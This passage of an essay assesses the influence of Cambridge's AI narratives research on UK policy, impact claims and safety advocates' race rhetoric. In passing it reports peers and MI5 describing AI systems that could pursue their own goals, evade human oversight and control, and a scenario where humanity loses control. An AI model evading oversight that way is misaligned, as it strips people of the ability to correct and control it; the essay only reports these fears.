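Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment narrowly missed the threshold. It is the only result that clearly suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The two impact results average roughly to a fall of 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is very small on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants in all groups of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

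This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that a frightening headline makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about people who see such headlines in newspapers for years. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which fits the results better than the article's title does.

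Hoes was less careful on social media, where she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, another LessWrong post, accepts her finding but objects strongly to the phrase. The experiment measured what people thought about the risks, so it gives no reason to call one of them science fiction.

### Later evidence

Later studies mostly agree with the experiments. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that, in European survey data, people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation and insufficient regulation. This is only a correlation, and some people may worry about everything. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if one fear usually replaced the other.

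News coverage doesn't seem to have abandoned present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with academic work on AI risk and found that the news put more emphasis on tangible problems for society, such as misinformation, malicious use, and economic and environmental harm. Talk of extinction clearly hadn't displaced these subjects, though a single comparison can't show whether they received less coverage after the warnings of 2023.

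Extinction may not interest the public enough to distract it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want more public pressure for AI regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" also remained extremely low after the 2023 statement. The LessWrong post describes a similar result from a March 2026 trial of 3,467 adults by Social Change Lab, a British research group. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and extinction scored 14. The group's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, acknowledges that messages that work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign.

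These results weaken the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but they support a different criticism, that such warnings may persuade hardly anyone to act even if they are true and do not harm other causes.

Messages about AI may also work well when they combine near and distant risks. The message that did best in Engagious' focus groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the escaped model, and ended with future catastrophes. It appealed to both conservatives and liberals. Focus groups run by a commercial firm are weak evidence, but the participants seemed able to consider both kinds of risk together.

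Governments are a harder case, because officials have limited time and a summit has a limited agenda. The UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits focus on warming rather than local air pollution, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Since both sides can find an example, a better test would compare how much staff time and money regulators and funders gave to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023.

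## Whether policymakers took up the research

The narratives team wrote their 2018 report mainly for policymakers, and Cambridge later told the UK's research assessors that the work had informed government policy. Whether it did depends on what counts as taking up research. Politicians and officials may only pay attention to it, for instance by inviting researchers to speak, or they may start to use the researchers' words. The research may also change a decision, which matters most and is hardest to prove.

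### Cambridge's claims and the evidence for them

The university made its case in the impact case study that it submitted to REF 2021. These are its main claims about public bodies and companies:

| Who took up the work | What Cambridge claimed | Evidence it cited |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords AI committee | The chairman found the team's input "revelatory", and a chapter of the committee's report followed the team's written evidence | The committee's report, the team's evidence and a letter from the chairman |
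| UK AI Council, which advised the government | The project directly influenced the creation of the Council's working group on narratives | A testimonial from a co-founder of CogX, an AI festival |
| World Government Summit in Dubai, 2019 | The organisers included a sub-committee on underrepresented narratives because of the team's work | Proof that Sarah Dillon took part |
| UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, 2019 | Dillon's workshop was "a significant step forward" | A testimonial from UNESCO's head of futures literacy |
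| DeepMind | The company planned a roundtable around Cave and Dihal's essay in *Nature* | DeepMind's briefing paper |
| Boeing | Dillon's study helped several groups in the company to understand how people see autonomous aircraft | A testimonial from Boeing |

A university writes its own case studies and chooses the evidence. The form has sections for a summary, the research, the publications, details of the impact and corroborating sources, but none for evidence against the claims or for what would probably have happened without the research. Panels then grade the case studies. In the 2021 assessment, these grades made up a quarter of the overall result, which helps determine how much public research funding a university receives.

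Testimonials can reveal things that no published document shows, such as why a committee chose a topic. But the university usually requests the letters, often from people who have worked with the researchers for years, and it has no reason to quote a lukewarm one.

Cambridge's evidence about the AI Council includes two quotations from a single testimonial, which Tabitha Goldstaub gave in November 2020. Cambridge attributes one to the chair of the Council and the other to a co-founder of CogX who was also the government's AI business champion, so a reader could easily take them for two people. According to the government's web page *AI Council*, Goldstaub was both. She was well placed to know why the Council set up its group, but she was also a supporter of the project. She had taken part in its fourth workshop and drawn on the team's research for her book, *How to Talk to Robots*, and the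 research had featured at CogX every year from 2017 to 2020.

### What the Lords heard and what they wrote

The claim about the House of Lords is easier to check because the committee published its own account. According to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), six of the committee's thirteen members visited Cambridge on 16 November 2017. They visited Microsoft's laboratory and two start-ups, and finished at the Leverhulme centre, where researchers from four projects gave short talks. Cambridge accurately describes the narratives team's part as an oral presentation to the committee, but the talk was not given at a formal hearing in Parliament.

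Dillon told the members that the real issue was incompetent machines, or ones whose values were not sufficiently aligned with society's, rather than malevolent ones. Kanta Dihal spoke about Asimov's laws of robotics, and Beth Singler about her short films on AI and the surveys that accompanied them. According to the committee's note of Dihal's talk, Asimov's laws form the basis of regulations used by the US Navy. In *From Homer to HAL*, she mentioned only a Navy report in which the laws appeared, so the claim seems to have become stronger at some point.

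The word "revelatory" probably comes from a letter that the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, wrote five days after the visit. He added that the committee had not considered the effect of fiction on public perceptions "in such a manner before". The letter is good evidence that the talks impressed him, but it can't show what the members did with what they had heard, because people often write warm letters after a visit and the committee's report was still five months away.

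Cambridge links the team's written evidence to chapter 2 of the report, on public understanding of AI, and the chapter's opening does resemble the project's own writing. The committee described AI in popular culture as "light-years away" from a more complex and mundane reality. It said non-specialists could be forgiven for imagining a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions".

However, none of the footnotes in chapter 2 cites the team's written evidence (AIC0238). AI researchers and other witnesses had told the committee that Hollywood and the press had made the public too negative about AI. For this, the committee cited the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the literary scholar Will Slocombe, the online grocer Ocado and the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. Slocombe is an indirect link to the project because he had spoken at one of its workshops. The committee also quoted the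 Royal Society on its public dialogue about machine learning, but not on fiction.

The members might therefore have written much the same chapter without visiting Cambridge, though the visit may have affected how they phrased its opening or how much importance they gave the subject.

Other witnesses blamed fiction less. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed to get twice as many clicks. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič accused scientists of inflating AI's potential so that they could win grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why AI researchers weren't working with the media to get the right stories published. The historian David Edgerton warned politicians against trying to make people embrace changes "dictated from above".

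The committee concluded that the government should neither intervene in how the media report on AI nor try to promote an entirely positive view of it. It said the government should instead recognise the need to build public trust in how to use AI, and explain the risks. The project team also advised against trying to control narratives, but they published that advice several months after the committee's report. The committee made no recommendation about fiction in this chapter, although fiction was what had impressed its chairman. It recommended that industry find ways to tell consumers when companies use AI to make significant or sensitive decisions about them.

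Another talk that afternoon seems to be reflected more clearly in the committee's report. Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) discussed malicious uses of AI and argued that scientists should consider all the ways others might use their research. The committee cited a study of malicious uses that CSER had published with other organisations, and recommended that funders require applicants for AI grants to show they had considered how their work might be misused. Other witnesses may have suggested the same thing, so this isn't proof of influence either. But we would hope to find a citation and a matching recommendation if the narratives team had changed a decision, and chapter 2 has neither.

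### The AI Council's narratives group

Goldstaub's claim about the AI Council is more specific. The AI Council (2019) agreed at its first meeting, in September 2019, to focus on data, skills, and "narrative and perception". Members wanted to move the conversation about AI "away from the extremes" towards "a more balanced narrative", and to learn from other sciences that had done this well. The project had compared AI with other technologies for much the same reason.

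Several people involved in the Council besides Goldstaub knew the project. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence had spoken at the third workshop, and Gila Sacks, one of the officials present, had taken part in the fourth. Claire Craig had a closer connection, having co-written the project's report while at the Royal Society. By 2019 she was provost of The Queen's College, Oxford, and a member of the Council. She missed the September meeting but attended the next one. The themes had come from individual meetings with members over the summer, so she could have suggested this one, but there is no record of who did.

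All this makes Goldstaub's account quite believable. But the Council's remit, as the government described it, already included improving public understanding of AI and "tackling negative perceptions" to boost confidence in the technology. A council with that task would probably have set up a group on public opinion anyway. The project may have influenced how members thought about the problem, and may be why they called it one of "narratives".

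The council's remit also differed from the project's aims. The researchers had criticised hype as well as fear, and the Lords committee had warned the government against promoting only a positive view. A council that wanted to boost confidence could easily use "narrative" to mean better publicity. Its members discussed the risk of extremes and what AI could not yet do, so their plans went beyond publicity, but their list also included positive news stories.

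The group started slowly. In September the Council named people to lead the work on data and skills, but had not yet chosen anyone for narratives. At an AI Council (2019) workshop in December, the group discussed categorising existing narratives and mapping who told them, because "the narrator matters as much as the narrative". By March 2020, according to the AI Council (2020) minutes, the group was still refining a survey to collect the narratives. The BBC had offered to categorise the results.

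The AI Council paused all three groups at the end of March 2020 in response to the pandemic and hoped to restart them when practical, according to its one-page *Covid-19* (2020). In June the AI Council (2020) decided to develop a broader vision for AI in the UK, with a "Roadmap" for achieving it. The September minutes of the AI Council (2020) show members still discussing a role for the working groups, but only in general terms. The December minutes of the AI Council (2020), and those of its three recorded meetings in 2021, show no activity by the narratives group.

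Goldstaub signed her testimonial on 3 November 2020, seven months after the Council had paused its working group on narratives. Cambridge quotes her as saying that the Council "has" such a group, which was at best formally true. She also said that Dillon and Dihal's research had contributed to the government's policy on AI, but she didn't name a policy in the quoted passage.

The AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, is probably where the group's influence would appear if it had any. None of the 16 recommendations is about narratives, but the word appears in a proposal for an online academy to teach people about AI. The academy would help the public to negotiate the technology's benefits and risks and to find "new narratives", and would do this continuously rather than through a single promotional campaign. In a passage on schools, the Council warned that people without a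 basic knowledge of AI would be vulnerable to "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear". This closely resembles the project's warning about false hopes and false fears, and Craig was one of the Council members responsible for the document.

The Council thanked about thirty outside contributors by name, including Lord Clement-Jones, Stuart Russell and Zoubin Ghahramani, but not Cave, Dihal, Dillon or Singler. More than 450 people had offered to help, so the four may have contributed without being named. Still, their omission would be surprising if their research had been an important influence.

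The Council made more progress on data. By March 2021 it had published a report with the Ada Lovelace Institute on legal ways to share and look after data (AI Council minutes, 2021). The government's page on the Council lists that report, the Roadmap and a survey of people working in AI, but nothing on narratives. The Council last met in June 2023. In *AI Council*, a short account of the Council's achievements, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology credited it with advice on national security, defence, data ethics, skills and regulation.

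The project can therefore be credited with some influence on what the Council discussed and the words it used. The narratives group published nothing that could have informed a decision, probably in large part because of the pandemic.

### Storylistening

In *Storylistening* (2021), Dillon and Craig propose a more ambitious role for stories in government. They argue that people who advise on public decisions should gather evidence from stories and consider it alongside other evidence, including scientific evidence. In their account, stories offer other points of view, help create collective identities, serve as models of how something might work, and help people anticipate the future. The book examines these functions in relation to climate change, the economy, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, and AI.

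Suppose officials were writing rules for companies that sell artificial copies of the dead. An adviser might start with "Be Right Back", the *Black Mirror* episode in which a bereaved woman buys a copy of her partner. The adviser could ask whose point of view is missing, and notice that the dead man never agreed to be copied. She could find out whether bereaved viewers recognise themselves in the woman. She could also treat the plot as a rough model of what might go wrong, since the copy is too lifelike for the woman to throw away, yet she can't love it. The ending might suggest a problem nobody had planned for, such as what customers should do with a copy they no longer want.

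An opinion poll would probably miss some of these questions. But officials can't learn from the episode how many customers would be harmed, and a different story could lead to different advice. Someone who chose *Robot & Frank*, for example, might conclude that artificial companions are good for lonely people. Officials would need a defensible way to select the stories, and the lack of one is also the main weakness of Cave and Dihal's survey of 300 works.

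The AI Council's plan to map narratives and their narrators would have been an obvious chance to try something like this, but the Council paused the group before the book came out. A convincing test would be a real decision for which officials collected stories, recorded what they learned and explained what they did differently as a result.

### Dubai, Paris and the two companies

Cambridge claims that the organisers of a Dubai roundtable on the governance of AI created a sub-committee on underrepresented narratives as a direct consequence of the team's work. Dillon chaired its expert group, but that doesn't show why the organisers chose the subject. Cambridge would have needed a statement from them to establish this.

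With funding from Boeing, Dillon and the researcher Olivia Belton studied how science fiction portrays aircraft that fly themselves. They then developed a storytelling game and had groups of non-experts play it to find out what people assumed about such aircraft. Technical failure, trustworthiness and worries about the climate were central to those assumptions. In December 2019, Dillon and Belton used this research in a workshop at a UNESCO forum in Paris, which drew more than 400 people.

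UNESCO's head of futures literacy, a field concerned with how people use ideas about the future, praised Dillon's "pioneering work". The praise shows that UNESCO valued the workshop, but the quotation contains no example of a policy or programme that UNESCO changed afterwards.

Boeing's testimonial is more concrete, since it describes groups within the company that had found the report helpful. But it is mostly about what Boeing expected to do. The company wrote that the research "will help us" and that it looked forward to using the findings. It was interested in the "perception and acceptance" of autonomous flight, so it may have used the study to design aircraft that people have more reason to trust, or only to make them sound more appealing.

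DeepMind was interested in public debate about the ethics of AI. By Cambridge's account, the company shaped a roundtable on the subject around Cave and Dihal's essay. If so, the essay influenced a day's discussion, but nothing in the case study indicates that it affected what DeepMind built or released.

Cambridge also reports attendance figures for events to which the team contributed, such as 88,811 visitors to an exhibition on AI at the Barbican in London and 44,000 participants in CogX's online event in 2020. Many of those people may never have come across the team's research. Lawrence-Archer's critical review of the project's book, in a journal on defence communications, is a better sign of independent attention, since he had no obvious reason to favour the book.

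### How the language of UK policy changed

In 2018 the Lords committee wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It discussed superintelligent machines, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The narratives team's position was close to this, but the view was common at the time. On the day the committee visited Cambridge, the head of Microsoft's laboratory also told members that AI was overhyped. The committee's summary doesn't mention Dillon's other concern, that an AI system's values might not match society's.

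For the next few years, official language was mostly about growth. In September 2021, officials described the forthcoming National AI Strategy to the AI Council. The Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) lists the strategy's three pillars: investing in skills, data and computing power; spreading AI across the whole economy; and regulating in a way that encouraged innovation and protected the public. Public trust was a recurring theme in the work, according to the Council's *Minutes* (2021) of an earlier meeting. The Council cared about trust partly because people who distrusted AI would be slow to adopt it.

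In 2018, the Lords committee had recommended a global summit on AI norms. The AI Safety Summit that the government held in November 2023 gave much more attention to extinction and other catastrophes than the committee had. A week later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, as part of its inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The narratives project is unlikely to have caused the increased attention to catastrophe, since its researchers had warned against dwelling on such dangers. The success of ChatGPT and public warnings by leading scientists are much better explanations.

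In February 2024 another Lords committee said the government's approach to AI was too narrowly focused on safety, as Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) reports. The committee wanted more emphasis on opportunities and on near-term security and social risks, and warned that a few companies could take control of the market.

In the debate on that committee's report, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a peer described AI systems that might pursue their own goals and eliminate or enslave humanity. He asked the other members not to conclude that he was "off with the fairies". In support, he pointed out that the committee had put the likelihood of existential risks above zero, and recalled a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize. His defensiveness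 suggests that the association with fantasy still made the subject awkward, but he didn't discuss stories.

By 2026 superintelligence had become an ordinary subject for debate. In Hansard's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron called its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity". In his question to the government, he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Cave and Dihal would have classed this as a fear of uprising, though Fairfax drew it from a security chief rather than a film.

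In Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), the government answered that some experts expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, by 2030. It was also providing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. In another exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer pointed out that many developers had themselves asked for tighter controls.

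Not everyone had changed their mind. Hansard's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026) records the Conservative peer Lord Ranger saying that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He was more concerned about helping small British AI companies in what he called a global battle.

These politicians relied on MI5, Hinton, the developers and expert forecasts, not on research about narratives. The research could still have had an indirect influence, since somebody who had attended the Cambridge talks might have become more careful about mentioning robots. But it would be almost impossible to distinguish that influence from the effect of seeing what AI could do.

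The narratives team had also worried about needless regulation, but so far the British government has been more willing to fund research on controlling advanced AI than to promise new laws about it. When peers suggested further regulation in January 2026, the minister replied that the government was prepared to take further action but she could not speculate about legislation (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

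## Whether AI safety advocates changed how they speak

Safety advocates and the narratives team both complained that films and newspapers had given the public the wrong idea of what could go wrong with AI, so their agreement is poor evidence that the team influenced the advocates. A citation would be better evidence, provided the advocates used the idea and didn't just list the reference. An advocate's statement that the research prompted a change of slogan or picture would be stronger still. People who belonged to both groups could have carried ideas in either direction. Without such evidence, one could look for wording that changed after 2018 and had no earlier cause. That test is hard to pass, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave everybody a reason to talk about AI differently.

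### Complaints about robots before 2018

In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute says AI researchers roll their eyes at headlines in which Hawking warns about the rise of robots. According to the institute, these articles, usually illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon, wrongly suggest that AI must be conscious, evil and in a robot body to be dangerous. A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it has experiences. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might harm us without malice, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam flood an anthill without hating the ants. It wouldn't need a robot body either, because with an internet connection it could outsmart financial markets or pay people to act for it.

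The institute made the same complaint about embodiment as the project and gave a reason for it. It also treated confidence as the project would later advise. It reported a 2015 poll in which the median researcher expected human-level AI by 2045 and some thought it would take hundreds of years, and it concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive.

The myths page is undated, but other sources show that the complaint is older than the project. In January 2015 the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and attacked CNET and BBC News for their headlines about it. Stuart Russell's 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which the institute recommends, had already argued that the worry was machines that make very good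 decisions, not machines that mysteriously become conscious.

The narratives team may even have learned from the advocates. Sarah Dillon warned the visiting Lords about machines with the wrong values, a danger the institute also warned about, and Russell had spoken at the project's workshop four months before her talk. But Dillon worried about machines that do their jobs badly, while the institute worried about machines that are extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal.

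Advocates did not object to fiction itself. The institute's reading list includes articles about the film *Transcendence* and an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario that it calls more plausible than the film's. In November 2017 the institute and Russell released their own film, *Slaughterbots*. In it, a company shows off palm-sized drones that recognise a face and kill with a small explosive charge, and unknown attackers then use them on senators and students. The film has no humanoid robot and no machine with a will of its own, so it avoids two of the faults the project listed a year later. The July workshop might have encouraged Russell, but he and the institute had been campaigning against such weapons since 2015, which is enough to explain the film.

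### People who belonged to both groups

The two groups overlapped. Russell, Huw Price and Murray Shanahan spoke at the 2017 workshop. Price had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's director, described the private conference behind the open letter in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which he wrote for the institute.

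All these links predate the narratives project, so ideas could have spread through them, but they aren't evidence that any did. Price's "low bar" argument of 2024 makes clear that the project didn't convince him that people worry too much about catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the most promising case of influence, because he wrote about the effects of language with Stephen Cave, who led the narratives team's centre.

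### The warning about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. The paper shared the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

Talk alone could do damage. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they relax their safety rules to get there first. Chinese officials notice, conclude that the Americans expect a decisive advantage, and speed up as well, so that the originally false belief becomes true.

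A third danger is that someone wins the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh raised it in *AGI* (2019), a set of talk slides on the Future of Life Institute's website. He noted that AI already involved many competitions in which the lead changed, but a race to AGI might have only one winner, whose lead nobody could later challenge. He suggested working on models for a joint development project and a global agreement to share the benefits, and asked what could replace the "arms race" framing. The 2018 paper also discussed how to describe AI in ways that would encourage collaboration, and what researchers themselves should do about the risks.

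People outside Cambridge were worried about an AI race before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished their paper in November 2017. The Future of Life Institute's reading list includes *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of competing AI teams that Oxford researchers published in 2013. One principle from the institute's 2017 conference was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, as Conn (2017) explained that August in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* The company GoodAI held a workshop on the subject in Tokyo, and Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership announced a public contest for ideas on avoiding a race, to open in January 2018. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh added attention to rhetoric, so their influence is best judged by whether later work shares it.

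Some academics did take up the pair's warning about the race narrative. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites them for the claim that risks come from the narrative as well as from a real race, and explains that the narrative makes ethical considerations look like impediments. It also states that a race was already long established. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists the pair's paper among its references. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued similarly that the emerging story of an "AI arms race" was mistaken and created significant new risks.

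### Did anyone stop talking about a race?

AI safety groups have taken the danger of racing very seriously, but many still describe AI development as a race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, has "An AI race" as one of its main headings and compares the competition to the nuclear arms race. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause described laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race. Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, two researchers at the Leverhulme centre, criticised that letter on their podcast, *The Good Robot*, and discussed the dangers of race rhetoric. If the centre's advice had reached the institute by then, these two researchers didn't think the institute had followed enough of it.

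The criticism is a little hard on the advocates, because it is difficult to warn people about a competition without mentioning it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own slides are headed "Racing and cooperating". It is more useful to distinguish between arguing that companies need restraint because they are racing each other and opposing restraint on the grounds that America must beat China. The Future of Life Institute's recent material makes the first argument. In its December 2025 podcast *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*, a former OpenAI safety researcher discusses competition between AI companies and the need for international rules. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, went further and argued in *Time* that AI is not an arms race, as Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* recounts. Her argument is very close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted, though she may well have arrived at it through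 her own work on slowing AI down.

Other people with ties to the safety movement did the opposite. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how some of them helped make rivalry with China the basis of American policy. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that allied democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and asked for a trillion-dollar building programme. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

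Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks in the story, which the article discloses. This makes the criticism more believable, since the author had some reason to leave the funder out.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner argued that if China is going to build AGI whatever anybody else does, a careful country that slows down only lets a less careful one win. The 2018 paper isn't enough to dismiss this argument as rhetoric. The dispute therefore depends on what China is doing. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI is mostly about using AI in industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do want AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had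 put $13 billion into OpenAI. However, China's five-year plan of March 2026 does cautiously mention exploring paths to general AI.

A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the American story of a race for global dominance largely a fiction, and says the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that no country is certain to race, and that if one country holds back, its opponents become less likely to race. That last claim matters most and is the hardest to check, because neither the United States nor its rival has tried holding back.

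Governments have mostly ignored the advice. *Yellow Techno-Peril* notes that arms-race rhetoric became more prominent over five years despite warnings that it was polarising and undermined safety. A British International Studies Association summary of research on national AI narratives describes the American one as a story about winning the race, or at least not losing it. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that year on "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this a "Regulation Sacrifice": if being first is all that counts, any rule that slows a company down seems to help the enemy.

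Talk of competition with China has made safety advocates' work harder. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it. He may have had other reasons, but the bill's opponents could use the slogan partly because so many people had been repeating it.

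There is also one sign of the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, reported by an American who was there. Still, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI.

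### What Daniel Stone found in 300,000 words

Daniel Stone studied advocates' own words in a year-long project with the Leverhulme centre and described the results at Girton College, Cambridge, in August 2024. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) drew on more than 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US, many of them from committee hearings, where companies, officials and campaigners address the same politicians. Stone also collected social media comments on those proceedings.

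Stone looked for narrative frames, his term for families of comparisons that share a logic. One speaker at the European Parliament, for example, described AI progress as a steady stream that surges forward and erodes boundaries, and called for protection against a deluge. Listeners know what to do about floods, so they will think of emergency plans. But the comparison leaves out the companies that develop AI, because nobody decides to cause a flood.

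These are the frames he found most often:

| Speakers | Main frames |
|---|---|
| Political leaders | Building, journey, war |
| Legislators | War, journey, machine |
| Civil servants | Journey |
| Technology companies | Race, often with substance or car |
| Advocates and academics | War, journey, ecosystem, building and many others |
| The public | War, mythical, machine, transaction |

Companies kept comparing AI development to a race, with a prize, a champion and rules to make the victory fair. The comparison leaves out whether to race at all. Civil servants said they were "on a journey", often without a destination, and Stone thinks politicians could hardly tell civil servants apart from the companies. AI safety advocates mixed their metaphors. One passage from a well-known campaign group described social media as having tentacles and holding people hostage, a creepy face as trying to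 blackmail journalists, and AI as a growing monster.

His most striking claim is that advocates push the public towards the companies' point of view. When advocates talk of war, he argues, people look for an enemy. Most don't think Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman is wicked enough to be the enemy, and they no longer believe AI itself is, so they settle on China. Supporting the American AI companies then seems sensible.

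This is a clever account of how the frames might interact, but Stone didn't test it by showing different frames to different people. He inferred the effect from texts and from his knowledge of opinion research. He supports his view with an experiment in which readers favoured more policing when an article described crime as a beast, and social reform when it described crime as a virus. Experiments on AI have found weaker effects of wording, and Charli Carpenter found none from the phrase "killer robots". A simpler explanation for why Americans think of China is that companies and politicians have been telling them about it since 2017.

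The finding that the companies use consistent language is probably sounder, but a count of metaphors can't show that they choose it deliberately, as Stone concludes, because people in the same business often talk alike. His example of the race frame also fits his argument poorly. It comes from Amodei, who was arguing for regulation when he told senators that, because companies race to be first, there should be testing and audits at regular checkpoints.

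The study also can't show how safety advocates in particular speak, because Stone grouped them with campaigners against present harms. One of his examples of war language is about companies invading privacy for profit, and another is about threats to humanity's existence. These examples may come from people who disagree strongly with each other, in which case nobody should expect them to share a story.

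In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) describes sorting 685 metaphors from a database by hand and comparing the groups with those in 82 earlier studies. He arrived at 22 primary frames, or 49 including their subdivisions. The paper does not report which speakers use which frame, and it leaves agreement between coders for future research to assess.

*Narrative Frames*, from Diffusion, the communications firm that Stone directs, does report a figure for agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The firm describes the method as peer-reviewed and gives the sample as 248,293 words and 862 coded passages, somewhat less than in the talk. If the passages were spread evenly over seven kinds of speaker and three jurisdictions, there would be about 41 for each combination,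 which is not many for comparing 22 frames.

Diffusion also sells advice on framing to campaigns and other organisations. Computer Says Maybe lists Stone's position at the firm alongside his work at the Cambridge centre, so he doesn't hide the connection. The connection matters because the research finding that advocates are losing through bad framing is also a reason to hire him. He told his audience to describe the future they want, say who is responsible for what, and repeat the same story for months.

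The Future of Life Institute's later campaigns at least name something worth defending. The page for its podcast *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety (with Steven Adler)* (2025) lists projects called "Protect What's Human" and "The Pro-Human AI Declaration". But any experienced campaigner might have thought of that, and the titles are no evidence of where the idea came from.

The project's way of thinking is easier to recognise among groups concerned with AI's present effects. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, commissioned essays on how mainstream narratives affect public understanding of AI. Ibison's *AI and the power of narratives* argues that references to science fiction robots hide how AI works and the harm it does to people and the environment. Tania Duarte, another of the essayists, wrote the guide to better images of AI with Kanta Dihal, and had worked on it before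 the foundation's programme began in 2023. But these writers mostly wanted less talk of existential risk, so their essays are hardly evidence that AI safety advocates changed how they speak.

### A sentence, a scenario and a book

The 2023 statement on extinction is 22 words long and does not mention robots, tell a story or explain how AI might kill people. The Center for AI Safety said it kept the statement short to make concerns about extinction easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. This wish to build a coalition is enough to explain the statement's form, without any influence from research on narratives.

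The statement is consistent with the Cambridge advice about robots but not with the advice about confidence, because it doesn't indicate how likely extinction is. It could hardly have given a likelihood, since people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. But it also doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, so readers may take an explanation from *The Terminator*.

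*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025, describes an American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The story has two endings, one in which people slow down and the result is wonderful, and another, called "Race", in which they carry on and humanity loses everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they had worked from trends, war games and expert comments, so the scenario came from forecasting.

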